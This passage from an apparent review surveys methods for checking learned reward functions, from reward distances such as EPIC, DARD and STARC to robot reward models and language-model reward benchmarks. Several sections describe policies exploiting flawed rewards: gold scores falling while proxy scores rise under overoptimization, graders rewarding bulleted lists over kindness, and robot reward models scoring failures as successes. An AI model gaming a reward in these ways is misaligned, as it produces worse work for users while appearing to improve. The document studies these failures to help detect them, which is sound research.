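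Better coverage lowers K, which loosens the limit on D. If each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, only 45 of the 405 transitions are possible. Testing only those, as Gleave and colleagues did in their grid, brings K down to at most 45, and D then has to be less than 0.003. At best, the tests would match the behaviour of both optimal policies exactly, and K would be 1. D would still have to be less than 0.125, and researchers would need to know the optimal policies already to design such tests.

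The theorem bounds regret in the worst case, so actual regret can be low even when the bound is high. In a simulated maze called PointMaze, for example, rewards at distances of 0.03 to 0.07 produced good policies. But finding this out required training policies, which EPIC was meant to make unnecessary. At the distances learned rewards usually reach, the theorem is too weak to support the consequence premise of the validation argument.

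### Moves that cannot happen

EPIC's formula draws the states S and S' independently, so it uses the reward for moving from any state to any other, even when no action leads from one to the other. A simulator's reward function can usually return a number for such a move, but a learned reward was not trained on anything like it, so its output could be anything. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

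Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose more realistic moves:

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')]

S' is now a state that could follow from a random action in s, and S'' is one that could follow from a random action in s'. The shaping still cancels. The last term can still include an impossible move, because S'' follows from s' and may not follow from S', but S' and S'' are at least close together. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC.

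Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on Bouncing Balls, in which an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls. They trained a reward model directly on a shaped version of the true reward, and a policy trained on this model did as well as one trained on the shaped reward. The model's distance from the true reward was 0.03 under DARD but 0.69 under EPIC, almost as large as an unrelated reward's would be. When they trained another model on data that included teleporting, its EPIC distance was only 0.01, which is strong evidence that the impossible moves had caused the first model's large EPIC distance.

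In Reacher, the robot-arm task, a policy trained on this kind of reward model had an average return of 82.3, while one trained on a reward model learned from preferences had only 32.8. The EPIC distance to the true reward was nevertheless slightly smaller for the preference-trained model, at 0.165 compared with 0.182. DARD ranked the two models correctly, but its distances differed only slightly, at 0.064 for the preference-trained model and 0.050 for the other. A researcher who saw only the 0.064 would have had little reason to suspect that the model would produce a poor policy.

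DARD is useful only if the dynamics stay much the same after the test, so it lacks EPIC's intended protection against changes such as slippery ground. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works badly when neighbouring moves have nearly the same reward, as when a robot takes very short steps and is rewarded according to its distance from a goal. Noise in the learned reward then hides the small differences between moves.

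Another difficulty arises when the rewards come from a fixed set of recorded moves. On a 10×10 grid, there are at least 10,000 combinations of start, action and end, but an agent that can move only to a neighbouring square will make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's averages assume that all the moves are there, so shaping no longer cancels when some are missing. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) demonstrates this on a task with eight states and a reward of 1 for every move, shaped with random potentials 1,000 times. The canonical form should have been the same every time, and it was when every move was recorded. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the moves missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

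Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a distance, SRRD, which adds terms to the formula and averages over transitions that are likely to be in the data. In their tests, it did better than EPIC and DARD when many transitions were missing.

### STARC metrics

Skalse and colleagues ask which differences between rewards are harmless in a single environment with known dynamics. Besides scaling and potential shaping, they identify S'-redistribution, which can change the reward for each possible next state as long as the average for every state and action stays the same. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 10 for one and 0 for the other has the same average as 5 for both. In a given environment, all policies have the same order under two rewards if and only if the rewards differ by a combination of these three changes.

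A STARC metric (short for Standardised Reward Comparison) measures distance in three steps:

1. Replace each reward with a canonical form that removes both shaping and S'-redistribution.
2. Divide each canonical form by its size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

There are many STARC metrics, because each step allows some choice. For the first step, Skalse and colleagues mostly use a formula they call Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL:

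C(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

S' is a random next state that action a can lead to from s. V(s) is the average return from s under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. The result is how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow the fixed policy than to follow it from the start.

In the robot example, if the fixed policy always goes straight to C, then V(A) = 5 and V(B) = 10 under the original reward, and V(A) = 3 and V(B) = 0 under the shaped one. Both rewards have the same canonical form: 4 for A to B, 0 for A to C, 0 for B to C and −5.5 for B to A.

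Skalse and colleagues measure regret as a share of what is at stake. In the robot example, the best policy has a return of 9 and the worst has 0, so going straight to C, with a return of 5, loses 4/9 of the range. They then consider every change from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. The worst-case regret is the largest share of the true return that any such change can lose. For every STARC metric d, they prove that

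L × d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × d

where L and U are positive numbers that stay the same for all pairs of rewards in a given environment. The upper bound means that a small distance guarantees a small loss, and the lower bound means that a large distance always reflects a real risk. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards put all policies in the same order. The bounds also apply to half-trained policies, which matters because training rarely finds the best policy. And any other distance with bounds of this kind can differ from a STARC metric by no more than a constant factor in either direction.

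The theorems show that L and U exist but don't give their values. If U is 1,000, a distance of 0.01 guarantees nothing. To use the upper bound in the validation argument, researchers would have to work out U for their own task.

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC has neither bound when regret is measured this way. Suppose a fair coin decides the next state whatever the agent does, and two reward functions both give 100 for heads and −100 for tails. One also adds 1 if the agent goes left and subtracts 1 if it goes right, and the other does the opposite. The coin accounts for almost all of both rewards, so their correlation is 0.9998 and their EPIC distance is 0.01. But the agent can influence only the part where the two functions have opposite signs, so, as with the tiny reward and its negative, the best policy for one is the worst for the other.

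The example doesn't contradict the theorem of Gleave and colleagues. ‖R‖₂ is about 100 here, so their upper bound on the regret is at least 16/(1 − γ), well above the actual regret of 2/(1 − γ). The bound holds but is useless, because it depends on the size of the rewards, and most of that size has nothing to do with the agent's choices.

If the agent moved to a place where it could choose how the coin landed, the two rewards would be nearly the same in practice, as EPIC's distance suggests. Heads would be the best choice every time under both rewards, and they would disagree only about a difference of 2 points in 100. Whether two rewards are close depends on what the agent can control, and a STARC metric measures closeness for one environment at a time. Skalse and colleagues reply that researchers can calculate the distance using the new environment's dynamics. This works if they know what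 the new environment will be, or can at least sample from it.

EPIC lacks the lower bound because it can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that order policies identically in every environment. For example, suppose both functions give zero reward except for one action in one state. One function gives 1 if that action leads to the first of two states and 0.1 if it leads to the second, and the other gives the reverse. The reward for the action is always positive, so both functions favour policies that take it more and sooner, whatever the dynamics are, but EPIC still puts a distance between them. Skalse and colleagues also point out that some of EPIC's theoretical results fail if the tested moves have different frequencies from the random states and actions in the canonical form, as happens when researchers test only the 45 possible moves on the grid.

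Skalse and colleagues also object to DARD. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for it. Its formula changes a reward by more than shaping, so the transformed reward may rank policies differently from the original. DARD can also still depend on impossible moves. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle, whatever the agent does. Two rewards are both zero for every possible move and differ only for impossible ones, yet DARD assigns them a nonzero distance.

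"STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" compares the distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. It calculates the regret between the best policies for each pair, then how well regret correlates with each of 223 measures. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for a STARC metric that used VAL but was otherwise calculated the same way. Measuring size and distance with sums of absolute values instead of squares raised this to 0.873. These details can matter more than the canonical form. With one choice of size and distance, EPIC's canonical form correlated with regret at only 0.052.

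The results were less encouraging in Reacher, where the states are continuous and Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. A shaped version of the true reward should have had a distance of 0 and the negative of the true reward a distance of 2, but the estimates were 0.90 and 1.71. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target. The order is right, so the metric could help researchers choose the best of several learned rewards. But if they have only one and its estimated distance is 0.9, they can't tell whether it is equivalent to the true reward or quite different from it. Skalse and colleagues think the sampling noise adds up because the calculation makes every error positive.

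VAL also needs an estimate of V, which in a large environment means training a neural network. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these distances were supposed to avoid.

### What the distances need

All of these distances compare one reward function with another, so researchers need the true reward function, and many of its values, to validate a learned one. Gleave and colleagues made 25 comparisons in PointMass in 17 seconds with a quick version of EPIC. Training policies instead would have taken over four hours. But the quick version looked up about 17 million reward values and the full version looked up more than a billion, which a simulator can supply but a person can't.

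For cases where the true reward is expensive to look up, Gleave and colleagues suggest using a substitute. Researchers look up the true reward a limited number of times, fit a proxy to the results, and compare all the learned rewards with the proxy. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one reward to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly:

D(learned, true) ≤ D(learned, proxy) + D(proxy, true)

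If a learned reward is 0.05 from the proxy and the proxy is at most 0.02 from the truth, the learned reward is at most 0.07 from the truth. Someone still has to compare the proxy with the truth, which takes more work, but after doing so once they can check many learned rewards against the proxy alone. Gleave and colleagues accept that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, and suggest that a large cluster of similar reward models is more likely to be correct.

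A developer with an essay grader could use a stronger grader as a proxy for true quality and measure the distance between the two graders. To learn anything about the original grader's distance from true quality, the developer would also need to know how far the stronger grader is from true quality.

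## Which cases were tested, and what a trained policy finds

A reward distance compares rewards only on the cases that researchers choose. If the learned reward is wrong on other cases, the distance can be close to zero even though a policy trained on that reward fails badly. An older method is to train a policy on the learned reward and check the cases that the policy reaches.

### Training a policy as a test

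Most of the hidden-reward experiments with MuJoCo robots used the older check, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. Researchers train a policy on the learned reward and judge the reward by how well the policy does.

Testing a reward by training a policy on it gives a false negative when the reward is good but training fails for another reason. It gives a false positive when the reward is wrong but happens to be good enough where researchers test it. For example, if the correct ranking of three places is A, B, C, a reward that ranks them A, C, B still passes as long as the agent can reach A. Three places have six possible rankings, and two of them put A first, so watching the agent go to A rules out only the other four. With ten places, 362,880 rankings put the right place first, and the agent behaves identically under all of them if it can reach that place.

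### Four learned rewards in a maze

In PointMaze, the agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained four reward models for this task on data generated from the true reward. One learned by regression on the true rewards of individual steps, and another learned from preferences between short clips.

The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which starts from an expert's demonstrations. A reward model learns to tell the expert's steps from a policy's, while the policy learns to resemble the expert by earning a high reward. In the state-only version, the reward depends only on where the agent is. In the state-action version, it also depends on what the agent does.

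Gleave and colleagues measured each model's EPIC distance from the true reward on three coverage distributions. The steps came from a random policy, an expert policy trained on the true reward, or a mixture that had a 5% chance of switching between the two at every step. They also trained policies from scratch on each reward, using nine random seeds, and averaged their returns under the true reward. The table gives distances multiplied by 1,000. Returns closer to zero are better.

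| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return | True return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
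| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Apart from Mirage, the distances predict the returns well. The policy's true return falls by 0.28 with the regression model, 0.38 with the preference model, and more than 20 with the two AIRL models. All three coverage distributions rank the four models in the same order. These results support the consequence premise, though only with four models on one task. None of the models has a distance between 0.1 and 0.4, so the experiment can't show how large the distance has to be before policies start to fail.

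The new maze has its wall in a different place, and a policy trained in the first maze runs into it. Gleave and colleagues therefore used the old reward models to train new policies there. The two good models still produced good policies, and the two bad ones still produced bad policies.

The new maze also shows how a false negative can arise. Policies trained on the true reward had an average return of −6.59, while those trained on the preference model averaged −5.04, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. A learned model can't be more accurate than the true reward, so the difference must come from policy training. A researcher who used only the rollout method would have ranked the true reward below two learned models.

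Judging the AIRL reward models by the policies learned alongside them gives a false positive. Those policies did well in the first maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, but new policies trained on the same rewards got −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the steps the original policies took but wrong on those an untrained policy takes.

### Mirage

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make their own measure fail. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where its value is higher than at the goal. The spot is far from the agent, on the other side of the wall. A random policy rarely gets there, and the expert is even less likely to, because the spot isn't on the way to the goal.

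With random coverage, Mirage's distance is 17.0, about half that of the best learned reward. With expert coverage it is 0.05, the same as the estimated distance between the true reward and itself, which isn't exactly zero because the calculation uses random samples. But policies trained on Mirage have an average return of −30.4, about as bad as those trained on the worst learned reward. Of the three coverage distributions, only the mixture reveals the problem, with a distance of 397.

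The figure of 17.0 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 3.49 to 35.2, probably because it depends on how often the sample includes the bad spot. Each estimate used 32,768 test steps. If a spot accounts for one step in 100,000, a sample of that size misses it 72% of the time.

Mirage is consistent with the limit on regret that Gleave and colleagues proved, because poor coverage loosens that limit. In a maze with a finite number of positions, if a policy settles at a spot that makes up one test step in 100,000, the coverage factor K rises to about 100,000 and the limit no longer rules out any amount of regret. If the tests never include the spot, the theorem doesn't apply.

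The mixture works because the expert takes the agent around the wall and the random policy then makes it wander. Extreme choices of coverage can rank reward models in the wrong order, which is worse than missing one bad spot. When Gleave and colleagues confined a random policy to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the regression model's distance rose to 705, compared with 558 for the state-action AIRL model, even though the AIRL model gives the worst policies. They recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. But the expert in their mixture was trained on the true reward, so a researcher without that reward would have to get an expert from somewhere else.

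Ordinary policy training reached the region where the learned reward was wrong without such help. A reinforcement learning algorithm tries different actions and repeats those that score well, so it tends to reach states where a learned reward is too high. Researchers could therefore train a policy on the learned reward, add its steps to the coverage distribution, and measure the distance again. Even then, they could miss an error that a longer training run would reveal.

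### RoboReward

No one can look up a physical robot's true reward, so people usually watch the robot and judge how well it did. A learned reward model could do the judging instead. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) tested whether a reward model's accuracy on recorded episodes predicts how useful it is for training.

Lee and colleagues began with Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, where the simulator supplies the true reward. They trained a vision-language model to watch a video of a whole episode and predict either success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, or progress on a scale from 1 to 5. Policies trained on either kind of predicted progress learned almost as fast as those trained on the true reward. Policies trained on predicted success did much worse. They chose the five-point scale because people find it easier to use consistently.

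They then took versions of the five-point model from several stages of its training, plus the original model before any training. For each version they measured the mean absolute error on held-out episodes, which is 1 if predictions are off by one point on average. They used each version to train policies on three tasks until the policies stopped improving. The correlation between a version's accuracy and its policies' performance was 0.83.

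A correlation of 0.83 means that accuracy accounts for about 69% of the variation in performance. This is good evidence that a very inaccurate reward model trains a poor policy. It is weaker evidence about which of two accurate models would train the better policy, because the versions tested ranged from untrained to fully trained, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. The policies also started from one already trained on demonstrations, so they probably strayed less into unfamiliar behaviour than a policy trained from scratch would.

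For physical robots, Lee and colleagues needed examples of failure. Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot recordings, supplied them with only successful demonstrations, and a model that sees only successes can learn to give everything a 5. They made failures out of the successes in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot, the same video is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove".
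- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that the robot appears to stop before it has finished.

Language models wrote the new instructions, and a vision-language model removed examples whose scores didn't fit the written criteria. Lee and colleagues added real successes and failures from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies. The training set had 45,072 examples. People checked all 2,831 examples in the test set, RoboRewardBench.

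When Lee and colleagues left the manufactured failures out of training, their smaller model's error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450. On the RoboArena episodes, where the failures are natural, it hardly changed, from 0.806 to 0.797. A test on RoboArena alone would therefore not have shown the difference between the two models. However, most of the benchmark's other failures were made by the same relabelling and cutting as the training examples, so the gain shows that the model learned to recognise manufactured failures.

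Benchmark averages also hide large differences between robots. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error (0.665) of the 22 models tested, but its error was 1.394 on recordings of one two-armed robot.

Finally, Lee and colleagues trained policies on a physical robot arm, using three sources of reward. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
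|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, had an error of 0.906 on the benchmark, so the more accurate reward model also produced the better policies. With only two models to compare, this could easily be a coincidence. The gap between RoboReward and the human on the drawer task is two trials out of 20.

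### Three ways to score a reward model

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained a reward model that predicts progress at every frame of a video and also picks the better of two attempts. The comparisons let it learn from failed attempts that nobody has scored. Liang and colleagues evaluate it with three measures:

- Value-order correlation is the correlation between the predicted progress at each frame and the frame's position in time, for successful attempts.
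- Kendall's tau compares the model's ranking of failed, mediocre and successful attempts at a task with the correct ranking. It is 1 for the right order and −1 for the reverse.
- The success–failure gap is the average final score of successful attempts minus that of failed ones.

A program that ignored the video and counted frames would have a perfect value-order correlation. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that such tests measure whether scores follow the order of events, and that successful demonstrations can't show whether a model distinguishes progress from elapsed time.

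Liang and colleagues trained three versions of their model and tested them on scenes that were not in the training data:

| Training | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau | Success–failure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column hardly changes, while the ability to tell good attempts from bad ones doubles. Liang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in simulation and also trained policies on the different versions. Policies trained on the version with failed attempts learned fastest on both tasks they tried.

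On a physical robot, policies trained on Robometer's scores improved from 20% success to 85%, compared with 55% for the smaller RoboReward model. On a task with two stages, Robometer reached 70% and RoboReward stayed at 20%. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, a mistake that changing the instructions was meant to prevent. The reward model also ended each episode when it judged that the robot had succeeded, so each of these errors both rewarded the attempt and stopped it early.

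The two teams' benchmarks rank the models differently. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) lists both sets of results. On RoboRewardBench, the larger RoboReward model has an error of 0.665 and Robometer has 0.750. On Robometer's ranking test, Robometer has a tau of 0.655 and RoboReward has 0.47. The robot experiments don't show which benchmark is the better guide, because Liang and colleagues used the smaller RoboReward model, which does worse than Robometer on both.

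Leng and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, also tested ten general-purpose models. All ten had a value-order correlation of at least 0.89 on new scenes, so this measure barely separates them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best tau, 0.823. In NVIDIA's own test, a model labels every half-second of a two-armed robot's work as normal, suboptimal or a failure. GPT-6 Astra found none of the failures. It was fairly good at spotting bad moments in general, so it may have missed the failures partly because it labels failed actions as suboptimal. NVIDIA's model, Flora, found 53.3% of the failures and wrongly labelled about 11% of normal steps as failures. A developer who needs to know when a robot breaks something would learn little from a model's rank on the other tests.

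### False successes and missed successes

If the reward is only success or failure, a single error rate combines two different mistakes. Precision is the share of attempts marked successful that really succeeded, and low precision means the policy gets rewarded for failing. Recall is the share of real successes that the model marks successful, and low recall means good behaviour goes unrewarded.

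*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured both on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks in which the simulator records whether each attempt succeeded. It used about 10,000 attempts for each of four groups of tasks, and compared Robometer, whose training data included LIBERO, with Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model with no extra training for the job.

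In the group with new objects, both models had precision and recall above 90%. In the group with new goals, Qwen3-VL had 24.5% recall and 61.1% precision. Robometer had 8.9% recall and 27.5% precision, so nearly three quarters of the attempts it marked as successful in that group had failed.

Wang and colleagues then trained policies on each model's verdicts and scored the policies with the true simulator. On the new goals, the starting policy succeeded 52.2% of the time. Training on Qwen3-VL's verdicts raised this to 56.8%, and training on Robometer's raised it to 61.8%, although Robometer had been far less accurate. In a second version of the experiment, the policy trained on Qwen3-VL's verdicts did better, at 58.2% compared with 53.2% for Robometer's. Each figure comes from 500 trials, so a five-point difference between the two models could be due to chance. Robometer's 9.6-point gain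 over the starting policy in the first version is less likely to be due to chance.

One possible explanation is that the test didn't include the kind of video the reward models later judged. Wang and colleagues measured precision and recall on videos from the simulator. The policies, however, trained in a world model, a video generator that predicts what the robot would see after each action, and the reward models judged those generated videos.

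A policy can also earn undeserved rewards when a generated video shows a success that the same actions wouldn't produce in the simulator. To catch these cases, Wang and colleagues generated a second video from the same actions with different random noise, and discarded the attempt if Qwen3-VL judged the second video a failure. With a world model that had seen none of the target tasks, this raised the average success rate over the four groups from 49.4% to 52.3%.

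Wang and colleagues also trained a small success classifier on ten demonstrations for each group. For failures, they used early clips and clips of other tasks, similar to Lee and colleagues' method but on a much smaller scale. Policies trained on the classifier got worse, falling from 43.4% to 31.7% on average. Wang's team thinks the classifier had learned what expert demonstrations look like and misjudged the clumsier attempts of a learning policy.

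Zhang and colleagues warn that a better policy doesn't by itself show that the reward measures progress faithfully, because the policy's performance also depends on how it explores, how it is built, how the robot resets between attempts and how the environment behaves. They add that an accurate reward model can still be too noisy or too slow to train a policy. A team that only wants one arm to open one drawer can rely on the success rate. To use the same reward model on another robot, or to train against it for much longer, the team also has to check the model's scores on the behaviour the new training produces.

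## Held-out accuracy and the language model that results

Researchers usually test a language model's reward model on pairs of answers that they kept out of its training and for which they know the better answer. The reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score, and guessing gets 50%. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), accuracy is popular partly because measuring it requires only people's preferences, not the true reward.

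Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores within each pair, so harmless changes to their scale or level don't affect it. If the consequence premise is true, more accurate reward models should therefore produce better language models, and researchers can test whether they do.

### A gold model in place of people

This test needs a true score for the answers a policy writes throughout its training, including kinds of answer that nobody has labelled. Human labels are too expensive for that. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. Their experiment copies the hidden-reward experiments in simulators:

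1. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labels 100,000 pairs of answers. It always prefers the answer to which it gives the higher score.
2. A smaller proxy model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learns from 90% of these labels. The other 10% are for testing it.
3. A policy is optimised for the proxy's scores.
4. Both models score the policy's answers as it moves away from its starting point.

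Gao and colleagues optimised the policy's answers against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n selection, they sampled n answers to a prompt from the policy and kept the one with the highest proxy score, which left the policy unchanged. In the second method, they trained the policy on the proxy's scores with PPO, a policy-gradient reinforcement learning algorithm, which makes high-scoring answers more probable.

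They measured the distance from the starting policy with KL divergence, which is 0 when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ more. Its unit is the nat. For best-of-n selection it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 16 answers is a move of 1.8 nats and picking the best of 1,000 is a move of 5.9. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

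Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The values of α and β depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. The starting policy's average gold score is set to 0, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.00 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers. It falls to 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who could see only that score would not know that the answers were getting worse.

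Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies led to higher peak gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well regardless of their size and amount of data, a claim close to the consequence premise.

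### Why the gold score falls

Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus random noise that varies just as much, and both follow bell curves. The proxy's accuracy is then 75%. If a developer selects answers whose proxy score is 2 points above average, their true score is on average only 1 point above, and the other point is noise. In this simple case, accuracy determines how much of the apparent gain is real, and selecting for higher proxy scores never lowers the average true score.

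Since the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues think there was a second kind of error, which grows as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward extra length even when it no longer helps. Held-out pairs resemble the training data, so accuracy on them can't measure this kind of error.

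### What later work changed

The reinforcement learning curve also fits results from methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested it on these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, and found that it had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve, so the data don't settle the exact shape.

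Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where answers vary in quality along a bell curve, they prove that

gain in true score ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the answers' quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The square root appears because the best of N random draws from a normal distribution is roughly σ√(2 ln N) above the average.

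According to this formula, moving the policy further than about ln(pM) nats brings no more benefit and risks making it worse. More data raises the ceiling slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score.

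Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting new labels during training should help. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained a proxy to predict an expert model's scores and updated it regularly. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but the policy overoptimised the updated proxy within 200 training steps every time. The policy took significantly longer to overoptimise a proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments.

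### How well accuracy predicts the policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the link between accuracy and policy quality directly. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimised one policy for the proxy and another for the gold model, then divided the first policy's gain in gold score by the second's. If the policies gained 0.6 and 1.0, optimising for the proxy achieved 60% of the gain from optimising for the gold model.

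The correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the link weak because proxies with similar accuracy often achieved very different shares of the possible gain. Under heavy optimisation, the gold score hardly fell with one gold model, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy.

For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the result best when the better answer in each test pair was of middling quality and the other was poor. For PPO, it predicted the result best when the better answer was very good and the other was middling, probably because PPO pushes the policy further towards the top of the quality range. Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two also improved the prediction slightly, raising one rank correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.69.

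*RewardBench 2* tests accuracy on a much larger set of reward models. Malik and colleagues had 113 of these models each pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven other benchmarks, which cover skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. The correlation between a model's *RewardBench 2* score and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87.

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged around 60, as long as they suited the policy being trained. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they came from a different base model than the policy did. They conclude that accuracy is necessary for this kind of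 training but not sufficient, and they advise developers to apply a top reward model's training method to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model.

### Testing with human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes rather than a gold model for the final judgement in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a language model on learned preferences. The researchers took nine popular reward models with high scores on the original RewardBench and had each one score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They then trained nine copies of the same language model, one for each reward model, to prefer the top-scoring answer to a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers, cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained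 models.

The nine language models had Arena scores from 1172 to 1216. The starting model scored 1178 before training with a reward model, and four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. One of these four was the largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters. Among the nine, reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce language models with lower Arena scores.

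Frick and colleagues used the votes to choose measures for their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The best predictor of the Arena results was plain accuracy on pairs of answers that Arena visitors had compared earlier, with an overall correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave most weight to the categories of prompt on which a reward model did worst, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. But with only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, and they compared many measures on the same nine. Both benchmarks report a kind of accuracy, so the result shows that the choice of test pairs can matter as much as the choice of measure.

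### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two graders that write out their reasoning before choosing the better answer. Their accuracy was nearly identical on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| PPE, human preferences | 65.1% | 65.2% |

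Lai and colleagues used each grader to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy in the same way. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved its average score on eight tests from 53.9 to 59.1, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

To find out why, they looked at the graders' reasons. In one of their examples, a user says a presentation went terribly. One answer is kind and offers practical advice in a bulleted list, and the other is cold and clinical. A grader picks the kind answer, but only because of the list. A policy trained with that grader could learn to write lists instead of being kind.

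Lai and colleagues measured how often a grader picked the right answer for a reason that didn't match a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, this happened in 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. Across several graders, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policies' average scores, depending on the benchmark. The share of cases where the grader made the right choice and gave a reason that matched the reference had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with those scores.

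These high correlations come from a small number of graders, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and checked the graders' reasons against them. But a more direct test supports the idea. Lai and colleagues trained two graders from Qwen3-14B, rewarding one whenever its choice was correct and the other only when both its choice and its reason were correct. The policy trained with the second grader averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the first.

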